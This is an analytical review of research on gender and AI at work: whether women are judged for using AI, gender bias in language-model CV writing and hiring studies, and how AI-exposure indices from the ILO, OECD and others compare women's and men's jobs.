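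In all these experiments, the researchers told participants whether the person they were judging had used AI. At work, colleagues often have to guess. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, asked 334 people to assess press releases by fictional freelancers and say whether they suspected AI. They suspected it in 42.2% of cases when the freelancer was a man and 35.3% when the freelancer was a woman. People who strongly suspected AI put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 40 out of 100, compared with 70 to 80 when they didn't suspect it, and the results were similar for male and female freelancers. If suspicion itself puts people off, men would lose more from it overall. But readers may also suspect AI because they already think the writing is poor.

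The results may differ because the engineers were judging technical skill in a male-dominated field, where they rated women lower even without AI. Participants in the other experiments were mostly members of the public, who were asked about writing, medicine or office work in general. The extra penalty may exist mainly in jobs where people already doubt women's ability, but none of these experiments tested this by comparing male-dominated with female-dominated occupations. If this explanation is right, the double bind applies more to female programmers than to the much larger number of women in clerical work, who would face the same penalty as men.

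The penalty also depends on the task and on who is judging. Reif and colleagues found that it disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, where people thought AI users were a slightly better fit. In another of their experiments, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to choose candidates who used it daily. This is some evidence that both women and men face a bind, since they can lose out whether or not they use AI, depending on the manager.

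Recruiters may also see AI skills differently from AI help with a CV. The Oxford Internet Institute showed CVs to 1,800 recruiters and HR professionals in the United States, the UK and Germany. Candidates with certified AI skills were significantly more likely to get an interview, and the certificates could help to offset gender-related bias. Using AI to write a CV may suggest that a candidate lacks ability, whereas a certificate is evidence of it. Women could therefore benefit from showing that they know how to use AI, even if some people rate them lower for using it.

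### Whether fear of judgement keeps women from using AI

Women may avoid AI because they expect a penalty, even where none exists. Lean In's *Women use AI less often at work and get less credit* reports that 29% of women and 22% of men worry that people will see their use of AI as cheating.

The engineering study looked at whether such worries affect whether people use AI. Çıtak writes that the researchers asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability after finding out that they used AI. Among those who expected hardly any penalty, 61% used the company's coding assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. The company had installed the assistant on every work computer, so lack of access can't explain the difference.

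But most engineers weren't very worried. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average level of worry was 1.96 for women and 1.75 for men. Expecting a penalty statistically explained part of the gap in AI use between women and men. The survey can't show whether the expectation or the lower use came first, though, and people who have never tried a tool may expect a worse reaction than they would get.

Fear of judgement could also lead people to hide their use of AI. Dupree and Liang cite a survey of more than 48,000 employees worldwide in which 57% hid it. If women hide it more than men, surveys exaggerate the gap in use. That might help explain why American browsing data showed no significant difference in whether women and men had ever tried AI. Dupree and Liang also suggest that people who expect others to doubt their ability may turn to AI to check their work. That would give women a reason to use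 it more than men, but most surveys don't find that they do.

This evidence moderately supports Seo and Chung's claim that confidence isn't the whole explanation. Their stronger claim, that the gap certainly doesn't reflect competence, needs different evidence. Because researchers make the CVs or code identical, these experiments can show that people judge the same work differently, but not how well women and men use AI.

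### Praise and encouragement from managers

In *Women in the Workplace 2025*, an annual study by McKinsey and Lean In, 21% of entry-level women said their manager had encouraged them to use AI, compared with 33% of entry-level men (McKinsey, 2026). The study surveyed 9,500 employees and covered 124 organisations in the United States and Canada, according to The Persistent's *Women Still Face a ‘Broken Rung’ to Promotion*.

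That is a substantial difference between people at the same level, and it is consistent with the smaller gap that Lean In found among American adults in general. But it doesn't show that managers treat women and men in the same job differently, because people at the same level can have different jobs. An entry-level analyst, for example, may have more use for AI than an entry-level receptionist. The figures are also self-reported, and two employees who get the same email about a new tool may not both count it as encouragement.

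The figures fit the claim that women fall behind because they get less support. They don't show what managers think of women who already use AI, and they aren't evidence that women are penalized for using it. McKinsey also found that 37% of entry-level women expected AI to improve their career prospects, compared with 60% of employees overall. The 60% covers both men and women and includes senior staff, so part of that difference may come from seniority.

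Praise is more relevant to the double bind because it is a reaction to people who have used AI. Lean In found that 23% of men and 18% of women who had used AI at work had been praised for it. Axios' *Women are getting less recognition than men for using AI* (2026) gives the men's figure as 27%, which would make the gap nine points instead of five. Axios apparently confused the figure with Lean In's statement that men were 27% more likely to receive praise. The survey was small, and only some respondents had used AI at work, so the five-point gap could be chance.

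## Gender bias in AI systems that hire and appraise

Seo and Chung describe a vicious cycle in which AI learns gender bias from past decisions and passes it on to new ones. This cycle could affect both hiring and appraisal. One of their closing questions is which biases grow when employers use AI for hiring or appraisal.

An experiment can show in an afternoon whether a system has absorbed a bias. A cycle of bias is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to follow an employer long enough to see the system's decisions become its training data.

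### How the loop would work

Suppose a firm builds its own tool to sort job applications. The loop would then run as follows:

1. Managers decide whom to interview. They invite 30% of the men who apply and 20% of equally good women.
2. The firm collects these decisions as training data, with each application marked "invited" or "rejected".
3. A model trained on the records gives higher scores to applications that resemble the ones managers accepted, so men score higher on average.
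4. Recruiters invite the people with the highest scores, and more of them are men.
5. The firm adds the new decisions to its records and trains the model again.

Deleting names and genders from the records may not break the loop at the third step, because other details also indicate gender. Women are more likely than men to take a career break (Gentle, 2026, *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace*). A model that marks down gaps in employment will therefore mark down more women, even if it has no data on gender.

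The loop can repeat a bias without amplifying it. If equal numbers of women and men apply, the share of men among those who pass is

men's share = r / (1 + r)

where r is the men's pass rate divided by the women's. In the example r is 1.5, so men are 60% of the people invited. What happens next depends on how each round of retraining changes r.

| | Retraining copies the ratio | Retraining multiplies it by 1.2 | Retraining multiplies it by 0.9 |
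|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% men | 60% men | 60% men |
| After one retraining | 60% men | 64% men | 57% men |
| After two retrainings | 60% men | 68% men | 55% men |

Repeating the same hiring bias every year is enough to make a workforce more unequal. If a firm with equal numbers of women and men starts to hire 60% men every year, its workforce will gradually become 60% male. Anyone who looked only at the payroll might think the bias was growing, even though it was the same each year.

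A bias can grow when an employer becomes choosier. Suppose women's and men's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the men's average a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If the employer sets a cutoff that 30% of men pass, about 22% of women pass, and r is about 1.4. If it raises the cutoff until only 5% of men pass, about 2.9% of women do, and r is about 1.7. The decisions become more biased even though the scores do not. If the employer retrains its model on those decisions, the next model may learn the larger gap.

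A bias can also fade if the firm trains its model on job performance. If managers held women to a higher standard, the women they hired should do better in the job, on average, than the men, and the model could learn to score women higher. But this works only if the firm measures performance fairly. If managers also underrate women in appraisals, the bias returns through the appraisal data.

Many employers don't have this kind of loop. When a recruiter pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, the developer doesn't normally retrain the model on that firm's decisions. The bias could still return through the text used to train future models, but much more slowly and mixed with everything else in that text.

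### How language models write and score CVs

In November 2026 the journal PNAS published *Automating inequality?*, a study of general-purpose models by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan. They had six language models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, then had models score the CVs and recommend salaries. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) registered a plan to describe the job seeker to the model as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

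The CVs for women and men differed before anyone scored them. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that the models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely help anyone get promoted. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program could still tell from the wording whether a CV was for a woman or a man 81% of the time.

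An earlier study in Nature found a similar problem. According to Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT wrote CVs that made women look younger and less experienced than men, even when it had the same initial information about both.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the average gap between women's and men's scores across all occupations was close to zero, but the gaps within occupations were larger. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Opposite gaps like these cancel out when averaged, so the overall gap can be close to zero even when there is bias within occupations.

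The researchers also found that the models scored a CV differently when only its stated gender was changed. A woman in a male-dominated occupation could therefore be disadvantaged twice, first by how a model worded her CV and then by how a model scored it.

In a hiring simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening in occupations that are less than 10% female. This gap matters more when fewer people pass. If 50% of men pass, 45.2% of women do, so men are 1.1 times as likely to pass (r = 1.1). If 10% of men pass, only 5.2% of women do, and r rises to 1.9.

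For any one applicant, a gap of 2.7% may matter less than random variation in scores. When Privacy International tested two commercial hiring platforms for *Humanless Resources?*, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. But a consistent gap adds up over thousands of applications, unlike random variation, which favours some women and harms others.

The models also recommended salaries that averaged 1.6% lower for women than for comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses that also found that salary advice for the same candidate varied by gender. Someone who treats the recommendation as neutral might ask for too little.

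In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, calls AI a mirror of the labour market. He also notes that the 1.6% difference is far below the real pay gap, so AI seems to reproduce the gap in a weaker form rather than amplify it. The comparison isn't exact, because the usual pay gap partly reflects differences in occupation and hours, whereas the researchers compared similar candidates.

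This evidence fits Seo and Chung's view that AI reproduces existing inequalities, but it doesn't show a general bias against women. The models' scores would tend to keep both women and men in the occupations where they already work, so a man applying for a job in a mostly female occupation would also lose out.

### Why other experiments found a preference for women

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 models on 70 occupations and got a different result. Rozado gave each model a job description and two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asked it to choose the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so a model that ignored gender would have chosen women half the time. The models chose women 56.9% of the time overall, and each of the 22 chose women more often than men.

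Carrasco Farré thinks the Bocconi study explains why earlier research was contradictory, because gains in some occupations cancel out losses in others. That can explain why some studies find no average bias, but it can't explain Rozado's results. In that study, the models preferred women in every occupation, including male-dominated ones, although the result for carpenters was not statistically significant.

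How the models had to choose probably matters more. When Rozado had them rate each CV separately from 1 to 10, women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, a negligible difference that is close to the average result in the Bocconi study. A model comparing two nearly identical CVs has to pick one, so a very slight preference can settle the choice. The models chose whichever CV came first 63.5% of the time, so order mattered even more than gender.

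*FAIRE* (2025) shows a similar contrast for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the Bocconi study. In one test, the model's scores for women's and men's CVs differed by no more than 0.08. But when it ranked candidates, women had an average position of 1.38 and men 1.62, where 1 is first.

Employers use both methods. They may score hundreds of applications separately and then compare a few finalists, so the same model could be close to neutral in the first stage and favour women in the second. However, Rozado used closely matched CVs, and a slight preference would change fewer decisions when one candidate is clearly better.

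The way a CV signals gender also affects the results. Adding a line stating the candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen in Rozado's test from 56.9% to 58.9%. Replacing the names with neutral labels, and balancing which label went to women, removed the preference. In the Bocconi study, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps when the researchers used names instead of stating gender, while GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

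Differences in training may explain why some models favour men and others favour women. Of the 13 models tested in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), only GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, favoured men. Ten newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and two showed no gap. Developers may have trained newer models to avoid discriminating against women and overcorrected.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) supports this explanation. Alignment is the training developers use to make a model behave as they want. Wang and colleagues studied 177 occupations and found that models favoured women over otherwise comparable men. If alignment increases the influence of gender, AI amplifies a bias in favour of women, the opposite of the bias that worries Seo and Chung.

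The Bocconi researchers found that asking the models to be neutral barely changed their scores, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation. The original gaps were only about 2.7%, so this too was an overcorrection, and even a weak push in training could plausibly reverse the gaps.

Not all recent models favour women. eWeek describes a study by Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi that used 332,044 real job advertisements from India. Medium-sized open-source models were more likely to recommend men than equally qualified women, especially for higher-paying jobs. The wording of the advertisements may have contributed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study in a Japanese context, suggests that whether models favour men or women may depend on how researchers set the task and on gendered language in job descriptions.

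Averages for women and men can also hide differences within each group. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that, in tests on about 361,000 fictitious CVs, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An employer that checked only the overall gap between women and men could miss the disadvantage to Black men.

### Experiments with real applicants

These tests used made-up applicants, but Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most of the applicants to record answers to interview questions. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then assessed the same 1,019 interviews.

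Compared with the recruiters, the tool scored women higher and men lower. Shortlists based on its scores had over 10 percentage points more women than shortlists based on the recruiters' scores. Its scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would do well in the job market over the following year. Other employers' biases affect that outcome, but a bias against women would have made a tool that rated women highly look less accurate.

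This result is hard to explain with a simple version of the loop, in which human judgements always pass their bias on to AI. The tool had learned from more than 125,000 interviews that people had rated, so in that version it should have scored women much as recruiters do. One possible reason it didn't is that two or three experts had rated each training interview on specific skills, which may have limited their bias. Another is that the tool used only a transcript, while the recruiters watched or listened to the applicants.

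In the same experiment, recorded interviews deterred women more than men. Among applicants who only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, with no difference between women and men. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. The recording seems to have mattered more than the AI, because telling people that AI would assess them lowered completion by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

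An employer that adopts both recorded interviews and AI scoring could therefore lose women at the interview stage but select more of those who remain at the scoring stage. A study of the scores alone would leave out the women who had already dropped out.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether AI assessment itself discourages women from applying. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024), some real applicants for a web developer job learned that AI would assess them, and others that a hiring team would. AI assessment narrowed the gap between men's and women's completion rates by 36%, because more women and fewer men completed the application. In an online experiment in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), AI assessment lowered application rates by 4.6 percentage points for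 women and 3.2 for men.

The settings may explain the difference. Web development is male-dominated, and surveys alongside the field experiment suggested that women expected human evaluators to be more biased than AI. Participants in an online experiment may have had less reason to worry about such bias. Irlenbusch and colleagues also point out that applicants in the field experiment might have been responding to what the use of AI suggested about the employer. In their own experiment, the women most likely to be put off by AI were those who disliked competition, and the AI gave these women the highest scores.

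### Whether a person makes the final decision

An AI score affects a job applicant only through how the employer uses it. In a second experiment in 2021–22, Avery and colleagues asked people who worked in tech to evaluate the web developer applications. The evaluators scored women substantially lower than men when they could see names, and equally when they couldn't. The gap also disappeared when they could see the AI scores along with the names.

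The field study *Your resume is your gatekeeper* (Pisanelli, 2022) also compared AI with human recruiters. In it, women were 69% less likely than equally qualified men to get an interview for a gender-neutral job, and automated screening reduced the gap by 43 percentage points.

Both studies show that an AI system's bias needs to be compared with that of the firm's managers. A mildly biased system may improve women's chances if the managers are strongly biased, but it worsens them if the managers are fair. Avery and colleagues calculated that their tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to leave fewer of them among the top candidates than human evaluation did.

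Human review won't necessarily correct a bad score. If evaluators adjust their judgement when AI rates women highly, they may also adjust it when AI rates women too low. Both platforms that Privacy International tested presented the algorithm's assessment as the default, which probably makes recruiters less likely to question it.

AI screening is also less common than general figures on AI in hiring suggest. Gentle reports a CV-Library survey of nearly 500 recruiters in which 83% said they used AI to make hiring faster or more efficient, but only 21% said they used it to screen CVs.

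### Whether anyone has observed the full loop

None of these studies followed an employer through all five steps. Rozado cleared each model's context between decisions, so one choice couldn't influence the next. The Bocconi researchers linked CV writing to CV scoring but didn't retrain the models on the results. Avery, Ip and colleagues followed applicants' careers for a year but didn't test whether the interview tool changed.

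The closest experiment is a simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. According to Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026), language models that gained experience in a simulated hiring task came to sort candidates from invented ethnic groups into different kinds of jobs, more than people did. Since the groups were invented, the models can't have picked up these stereotypes from their training data. This is good evidence that feedback from hiring decisions can create bias, but it doesn't show what happens to gender bias when a real firm retrains its system.

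An employer could test for the loop fairly cheaply by running a fixed set of CVs, identical except for gender, through each new version of its system. If r stayed at 1.5, the system would be repeating its bias, and if r rose with each retraining on the firm's own decisions, the bias would be growing. The firm would have to test each occupation separately, since the Bocconi results show that an average can easily hide a gap.

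Appraisal needs its own tests because these experiments covered hiring and salary advice rather than reviews of existing staff. The loop might be stronger in appraisal, since a firm can collect new ratings of the same people every year, but this is speculation.

The evidence supports Seo and Chung's claim that AI absorbs gender stereotypes, most clearly in how language models write CVs and how the Bocconi study's models scored applicants in very male or very female occupations. It doesn't support the claim that AI hiring systems generally disadvantage women, since many models favour women and the commercial interview tool scored them higher than recruiters did. The vicious cycle is a plausible hypothesis for firms that retrain a system on their own decisions, but these studies don't show it happening.

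## How jobs are scored for exposure to AI, and how women's and men's jobs compare

Seo and Chung write that women make up a larger share of the workers in the most exposed jobs in countries like the United States. They add that female-dominated jobs are twice as likely to be replaced, citing predictions by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. But the ILO's figures measure exposure, not replacement, and other researchers have found that women and men are about equally exposed. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score jobs.

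### How researchers score an occupation

Researchers studying the United States usually take each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a government database of occupations. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used seven language models to rate O\*NET's 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks on whether AI could cut the time the task takes by at least half without making the result worse.

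A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could save that much time on its own, and 0 if AI couldn't save that much at all. It scores a half if the saving would need extra software, access to company data or an ability to interpret images. Mouchel and colleagues then averaged the task scores, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working week:

occupation's score = Σ (share of working time × task score)

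An imaginary payroll clerk might come out like this:

| Task | Share of time | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering hours | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Checking deductions against company records | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Talking to staff in person | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | | 0.6 |

A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that AI could do 60% of the clerk's work. Entering hours takes a fifth of the week, and it gets the full point because AI could save at least half of that time. The half point for checking deductions depends on software that the firm may not have.

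How much credit to give for missing software is a matter of judgement. With no credit the clerk would score 0.4, and with full credit 0.8. The half point comes from a 2023 benchmark by Eloundou and colleagues, which researchers were still using in 2026. Mouchel and colleagues counted fewer exposed workers than the benchmark when they kept the half point and adjusted their scores to fit data on how people use Claude, but more when they gave no credit for missing software. They say no data can settle which choice is right.

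### From occupations to women and men

To compare women with men, researchers combine the occupation scores with employment figures. For any group of workers,

group's exposure = Σ (sᵢ × Eᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of the group that works in occupation i and Eᵢ is that occupation's score.

Suppose an economy has only two kinds of work. Clerical work scores 0.6 and building work 0.2. If 30% of women and 10% of men do clerical work and everyone else builds, then

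women's exposure = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

men's exposure = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

Women's average exposure score is a third higher than men's, although a female clerk and a male clerk do the same tasks and have the same score. The gap of 0.08 is the difference between the shares of women and men who do clerical work (0.2) multiplied by the difference between the scores for clerical work and the other kind of work (0.4). The gap would disappear if AI were equally good at both kinds of work.

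A smaller gap between women's and men's exposure isn't necessarily good for women, because the gap can shrink when AI becomes able to do more of everybody's work. For example, if better machines raised the score for building work to 0.5, the gap would almost close, with women's exposure at 0.53 and men's at 0.51.

### The ILO's index

The ILO published its current index in 2025. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026) adapted the method for the Greater London Authority, London's regional government, and describes it in detail in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*.

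The ILO's researchers started from almost 30,000 tasks in Poland's classification of occupations. According to United Nations University, they chose Poland because it falls between the richest economies and emerging ones. They asked 1,640 workers how far generative AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, and international experts reviewed 608 of these. The researchers then used two language models to score the remaining tasks, with the corrected ratings as a guide.

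The researchers averaged the task scores for each occupation in the international classification. They gave every task equal weight because the classification doesn't record how important each task is. Filling in a form once a month therefore counts as much towards a receptionist's score as greeting visitors all day.

They also measured how much the scores varied within an occupation. Suppose two occupations both average 0.6. Every task in the first scores about 0.6, while half the tasks in the second score 0.9 and half score 0.3. The second occupation has many tasks that still need a person, so the ILO considers it less open to automation. It sorts occupations into bands on this basis. Dwan-O'Reilly merged the two lowest bands into "limited exposure".

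| Band | Average exposure | Variation between tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | High | Low | Administrative staff, bookkeepers, brokers |
| 3 | Significant | High | Accountants, economists, software developers |
| 2 | Moderate | High | Management consultants, marketing professionals |
| 1 | Low | High | Sales assistants, laboratory technicians |
| Limited exposure | Low | Low to moderate | Carpenters, care workers, primary school teachers |

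Variation protects workers less than the bands might suggest, because an employer can give the tasks that still need a person to fewer people.

About 25% of workers worldwide have some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% are in the top exposure band, according to *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025). In high-income countries, the top band contains 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's, according to United Nations University. The gap is mainly because so many women in those countries work in clerical and administrative jobs.

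These figures depend on how people rate clerical work. When the ILO updated its 2023 index in 2025, it lowered the scores of several clerical tasks because people still had to oversee the tools. It also raised the scores of some professional and technical jobs. Both changes probably reduced the difference in exposure between women and men.

Seo and Chung's "twice as likely" claim matches different figures, from an ILO brief of 5 March 2026. Manila Bulletin (2026) reports that about 29% of female-dominated occupations were exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. These are percentages of occupations, not of workers. According to People Matters, the ILO classed 82 of 436 occupations as female-dominated and 89 as male-dominated, so roughly 24 female-dominated occupations were exposed, compared with roughly 14 male-dominated ones.

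This kind of count gives an occupation with a thousand workers the same weight as one with a million. It also leaves out the 61% of occupations that the ILO classed as mixed, where many women work. The figures of 9.6% and 3.5% better measure the chance that a woman or a man holds a highly exposed job, and they would have given Seo and Chung a larger ratio.

### Why "exposed" does not mean "replaced"

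HRD's *GenAI to hit women's jobs more than men's, ILO warns* quotes the ILO as saying that female-dominated occupations were "almost twice as likely to be exposed to GenAI". Seo and Chung dropped "almost", changed "exposed" to "replaced" and called the result a prediction.

The ILO has repeatedly warned against reading its scores this way. Fast Company Middle East quotes the 2025 report as saying that exposure "does not imply the immediate automation of an entire occupation". Fortune (2025) explains that the clerical jobs at the top of the index still need people in some capacity. Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026) summarises a later ILO brief on the problem as saying that the indicators don't predict whether AI will displace jobs, transform them or make workers more productive. Digital Watch's *ILO warns against treating AI exposure indicators as job-loss forecasts*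 reports that the ILO recommends using them as early signals alongside other economic data.

Simple arithmetic shows why exposure can't predict job losses by itself. If AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of work by a share s, and the amount of work customers want grows by a share g, then

workers needed afterwards = workers needed before × (1 − s) × (1 + g)

Clerks' exposure score is the same whether their employer ends up needing fewer of them or more. For example, if a company has ten clerks running payrolls for other firms and AI saves 30% of their time, it needs seven clerks for the same amount of business. If it cuts its prices and wins 20% more business, it needs between eight and nine. If business grows by 43%, it needs all ten, and beyond that it has to hire.

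This arithmetic gives some support to Seo and Chung's worry about clerical jobs. Most organisations run a payroll only for their own staff, and they won't pay more people because payslips have become cheaper to produce. For payroll clerks, g is therefore close to zero, and any time saved is more likely to lead to job losses. A software firm that can sell more programs at a lower price has more room to grow. But this argument depends on demand, which the ILO's scores don't measure.

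Female-dominated occupations are about twice as likely to be exposed to AI, but they would be about twice as likely to be replaced only if employers replaced the same proportion of exposed occupations in both groups. If employers instead replaced 10% of the exposed female-dominated occupations and 20% of the exposed male-dominated ones, 2.9% of all female-dominated occupations and 3.2% of all male-dominated ones would be replaced, so male-dominated occupations would be slightly more likely to be replaced.

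Jobs can also disappear without anyone being laid off. Dwan-O'Reilly points out that automation may lead firms to recruit more slowly, or not to fill a post when somebody leaves. The people who lose out are then those who would have been hired, who aren't necessarily the same age or sex as the people who hold those jobs now.

### Studies that find women and men about equally exposed

The OECD compared women's and men's exposure to AI across 22 countries, using 2022 employment data, and found that it was roughly the same overall. It measured exposure by how much the abilities an occupation requires overlap with the abilities of AI, rather than by scoring tasks.

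The best-known measure of this type is by Felten and colleagues. As Dwan-O'Reilly describes it, people rated how closely ten uses of AI, such as image generation, related to 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech. The researchers then weighted each ability by how much an occupation needs it. A job that requires a lot of reasoning gets a high score even if the worker spends half the day on site, because the measure doesn't assess whether AI could do any particular task.

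Which occupations rank as most exposed to AI depends on the scoring method. In the ILO's index, administrative workers and bookkeepers are in the highest band. In the OECD's ranking, most of the top occupations are professional and managerial ones dominated by men, and clerks are a little lower. Business professionals also rank very high, though more than half of them are women.

The two methods can give very different results for teachers. The OECD found that teaching professionals, most of whom are women, were about as exposed as clerks. Dwan-O'Reilly lists primary school teachers among the occupations with limited exposure on the ILO's scores. Teachers score higher when jobs are scored by ability, because AI partly shares their ability to explain and reason, and lower when jobs are scored by task, because a chatbot can't do tasks such as keeping order in a room of seven-year-olds.

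Women and men can have the same average exposure to AI but hold different kinds of exposed jobs. Many of the exposed women are clerks without a degree, while many of the exposed men are graduates in technical or senior jobs. The OECD notes that some research links AI exposure to better outcomes for people with more education. If that pattern holds, the two groups could fare very differently.

Dwan-O'Reilly found a similar combination in London using the ILO's scores. About 46% of London's workers, or almost 2.4 million people, are in one of the four exposed bands, and the proportion is similar for women and men. But 8% of women are in the most exposed band, compared with 4% of men. Women hold almost 60% of the jobs in this band but 45% of all jobs in London. Nearly nine in ten workers in this band have administrative roles.

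Dwan-O'Reilly had to match the international occupations to British ones, which often don't correspond one to one, and used personal judgement to assign some bands. Small differences in the London figures may therefore not be real. A gap of 8% to 4% is less likely to result from these choices, because it comes almost entirely from administrative jobs, which are at the top of the ILO's index under any reasonable matching.

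### Which technology counts as AI

The OECD's brief, *Algorithm and Eve*, covers AI in general, while the ILO's index covers only generative AI. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) uses both a language-model score and an older ability-based one, and cautions that putting them on the same scale doesn't mean they cover the same technology. The technology covered can change whether women's or men's jobs appear more exposed, as it did when Cerquitelli compared large language models with AI innovation in general.

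In *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), exposure to robots was highest in the group of occupations with the fewest women, at +1.11 on a standardised scale, and fell to −0.48 in the group with the most women. Across 22 families of occupations, the ranking by exposure to robots was almost the reverse of the ranking by exposure to language models, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction and extraction was the family most exposed to robots and least exposed to language models, and the opposite was true of computing.

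The finding that women are more exposed applies specifically to AI that works with text. In the two-occupation example, robots that could lay bricks would raise the score for building work and nearly close the gap. London's transport jobs are a more realistic case. They score low for generative AI, but Dwan-O'Reilly thinks self-driving vehicles and other automation could change them in the medium term.

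Seo and Chung are mainly interested in generative AI, so the ILO's index is a reasonable choice. But their conclusion is about AI and the labour market as a whole, so they would also need to consider the technologies that could replace men's manual work.

### Where researchers draw the line

How women's and men's exposure compares depends on how high a score researchers require before they count a worker as "exposed". In London, women and men are about equally likely to be in the exposed bands overall, but women are twice as likely as men to be in the top band.

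The figures in the ILO's March brief also depend on the cutoff for counting an occupation as exposed. Emerging Europe's *Mind the AI gender gap* reports that 16% of female-dominated occupations were in the most exposed categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. That is a ratio of about five, instead of about two with a broader cutoff.

The larger ratio is also more sensitive to small changes in scores, because it compares about 13 female-dominated occupations with only three male-dominated ones. If two more male-dominated occupations had scored slightly higher, they would have crossed the cutoff, raising the men's figure to nearly 6% and lowering the ratio to less than three. Averages don't have this problem because they don't use a cutoff, but they can hide a group of highly exposed people, as the OECD's average does with female clerks.

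### Which country

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) applied the group formula to national employment figures, using the ILO's occupation scores. Women were more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries. In the median country, the gap was 13.7% of national exposure.

| Country | Women's exposure | Men's exposure | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0.317 | 0.228 | 39% higher |
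| Philippines | 0.296 | 0.221 | 34% higher |
| India | 0.200 | 0.224 | 11% lower |
| Pakistan | 0.197 | 0.234 | 16% lower |

Each occupation has the same score in every country, so these differences come entirely from the jobs that women and men hold. Many women in the Philippines and Jamaica work in offices, shops and services, while more women in India and Pakistan work in farming and household businesses. Differences in how many women and men do white-collar work explain about half of the variation across countries in the gap between women's and men's exposure, and including sales work raises this to 88%.

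Women in India and Pakistan gain little from their lower exposure to AI. Chatbots don't threaten subsistence farming, but they also do little to help it, and the work pays badly. If more Indian women moved into office jobs, their exposure would rise, but most of them would probably be better off.

The ILO's own brief similarly reports that women are more exposed in 88% of the countries it analysed, according to Manila Bulletin. OHS Reps' *ILO Report* puts the number of countries at 84. Both the brief and Murugan and colleagues' analysis rely on ILO scores, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. If the ILO has overrated the exposure of clerical work, both have the same error.

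The method also assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country. But a secretary in Manila may spend the day on paper forms while one in London spends it on email, and AI can help much more with email.

The gap in exposure between women and men also varies within a country. On the same scores, it is modest across the UK and almost absent in London. Dwan-O'Reilly found that 64% of men across the UK are in jobs with limited exposure, compared with 54% in London, where more men work in professional jobs and fewer in construction. That leaves 36% of UK men in exposed jobs. The figure for all UK workers is 38%, so the figure for women must be higher than that.

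Seo and Chung's statement about "countries like the US" fits the ILO's figures for the top band in high-income countries. It also fits the findings of Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues (2025). In *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, they studied six economies at different income levels and found a higher share of women than men in exposed occupations in most of them. The statement would be less accurate for a measure like the OECD's, where men hold most of the highest-scoring jobs.

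### What the scores leave out

An exposure score doesn't include an employer's cost of using AI. A firm with two payroll clerks might have to pay for software, connect it to its records and have somebody check the results, and the savings may not cover those costs. A firm with two hundred clerks can spread the same costs over far more work. Official surveys in March 2026 suggested that between 45% and 67% of the largest British businesses used AI, compared with 25% to 40% of smaller ones, according to Dwan-O'Reilly. The upper figures include firms that weren't sure.

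Dwan-O'Reilly expects healthcare and education to adopt AI more cautiously than finance or computing, because their mistakes are serious and they have to protect patients and children. These two industries employ almost 43,000, or 14%, of the Londoners in the top band. A hospital secretary and a bank secretary have the same exposure score, but the bank will probably automate the secretary's work first.

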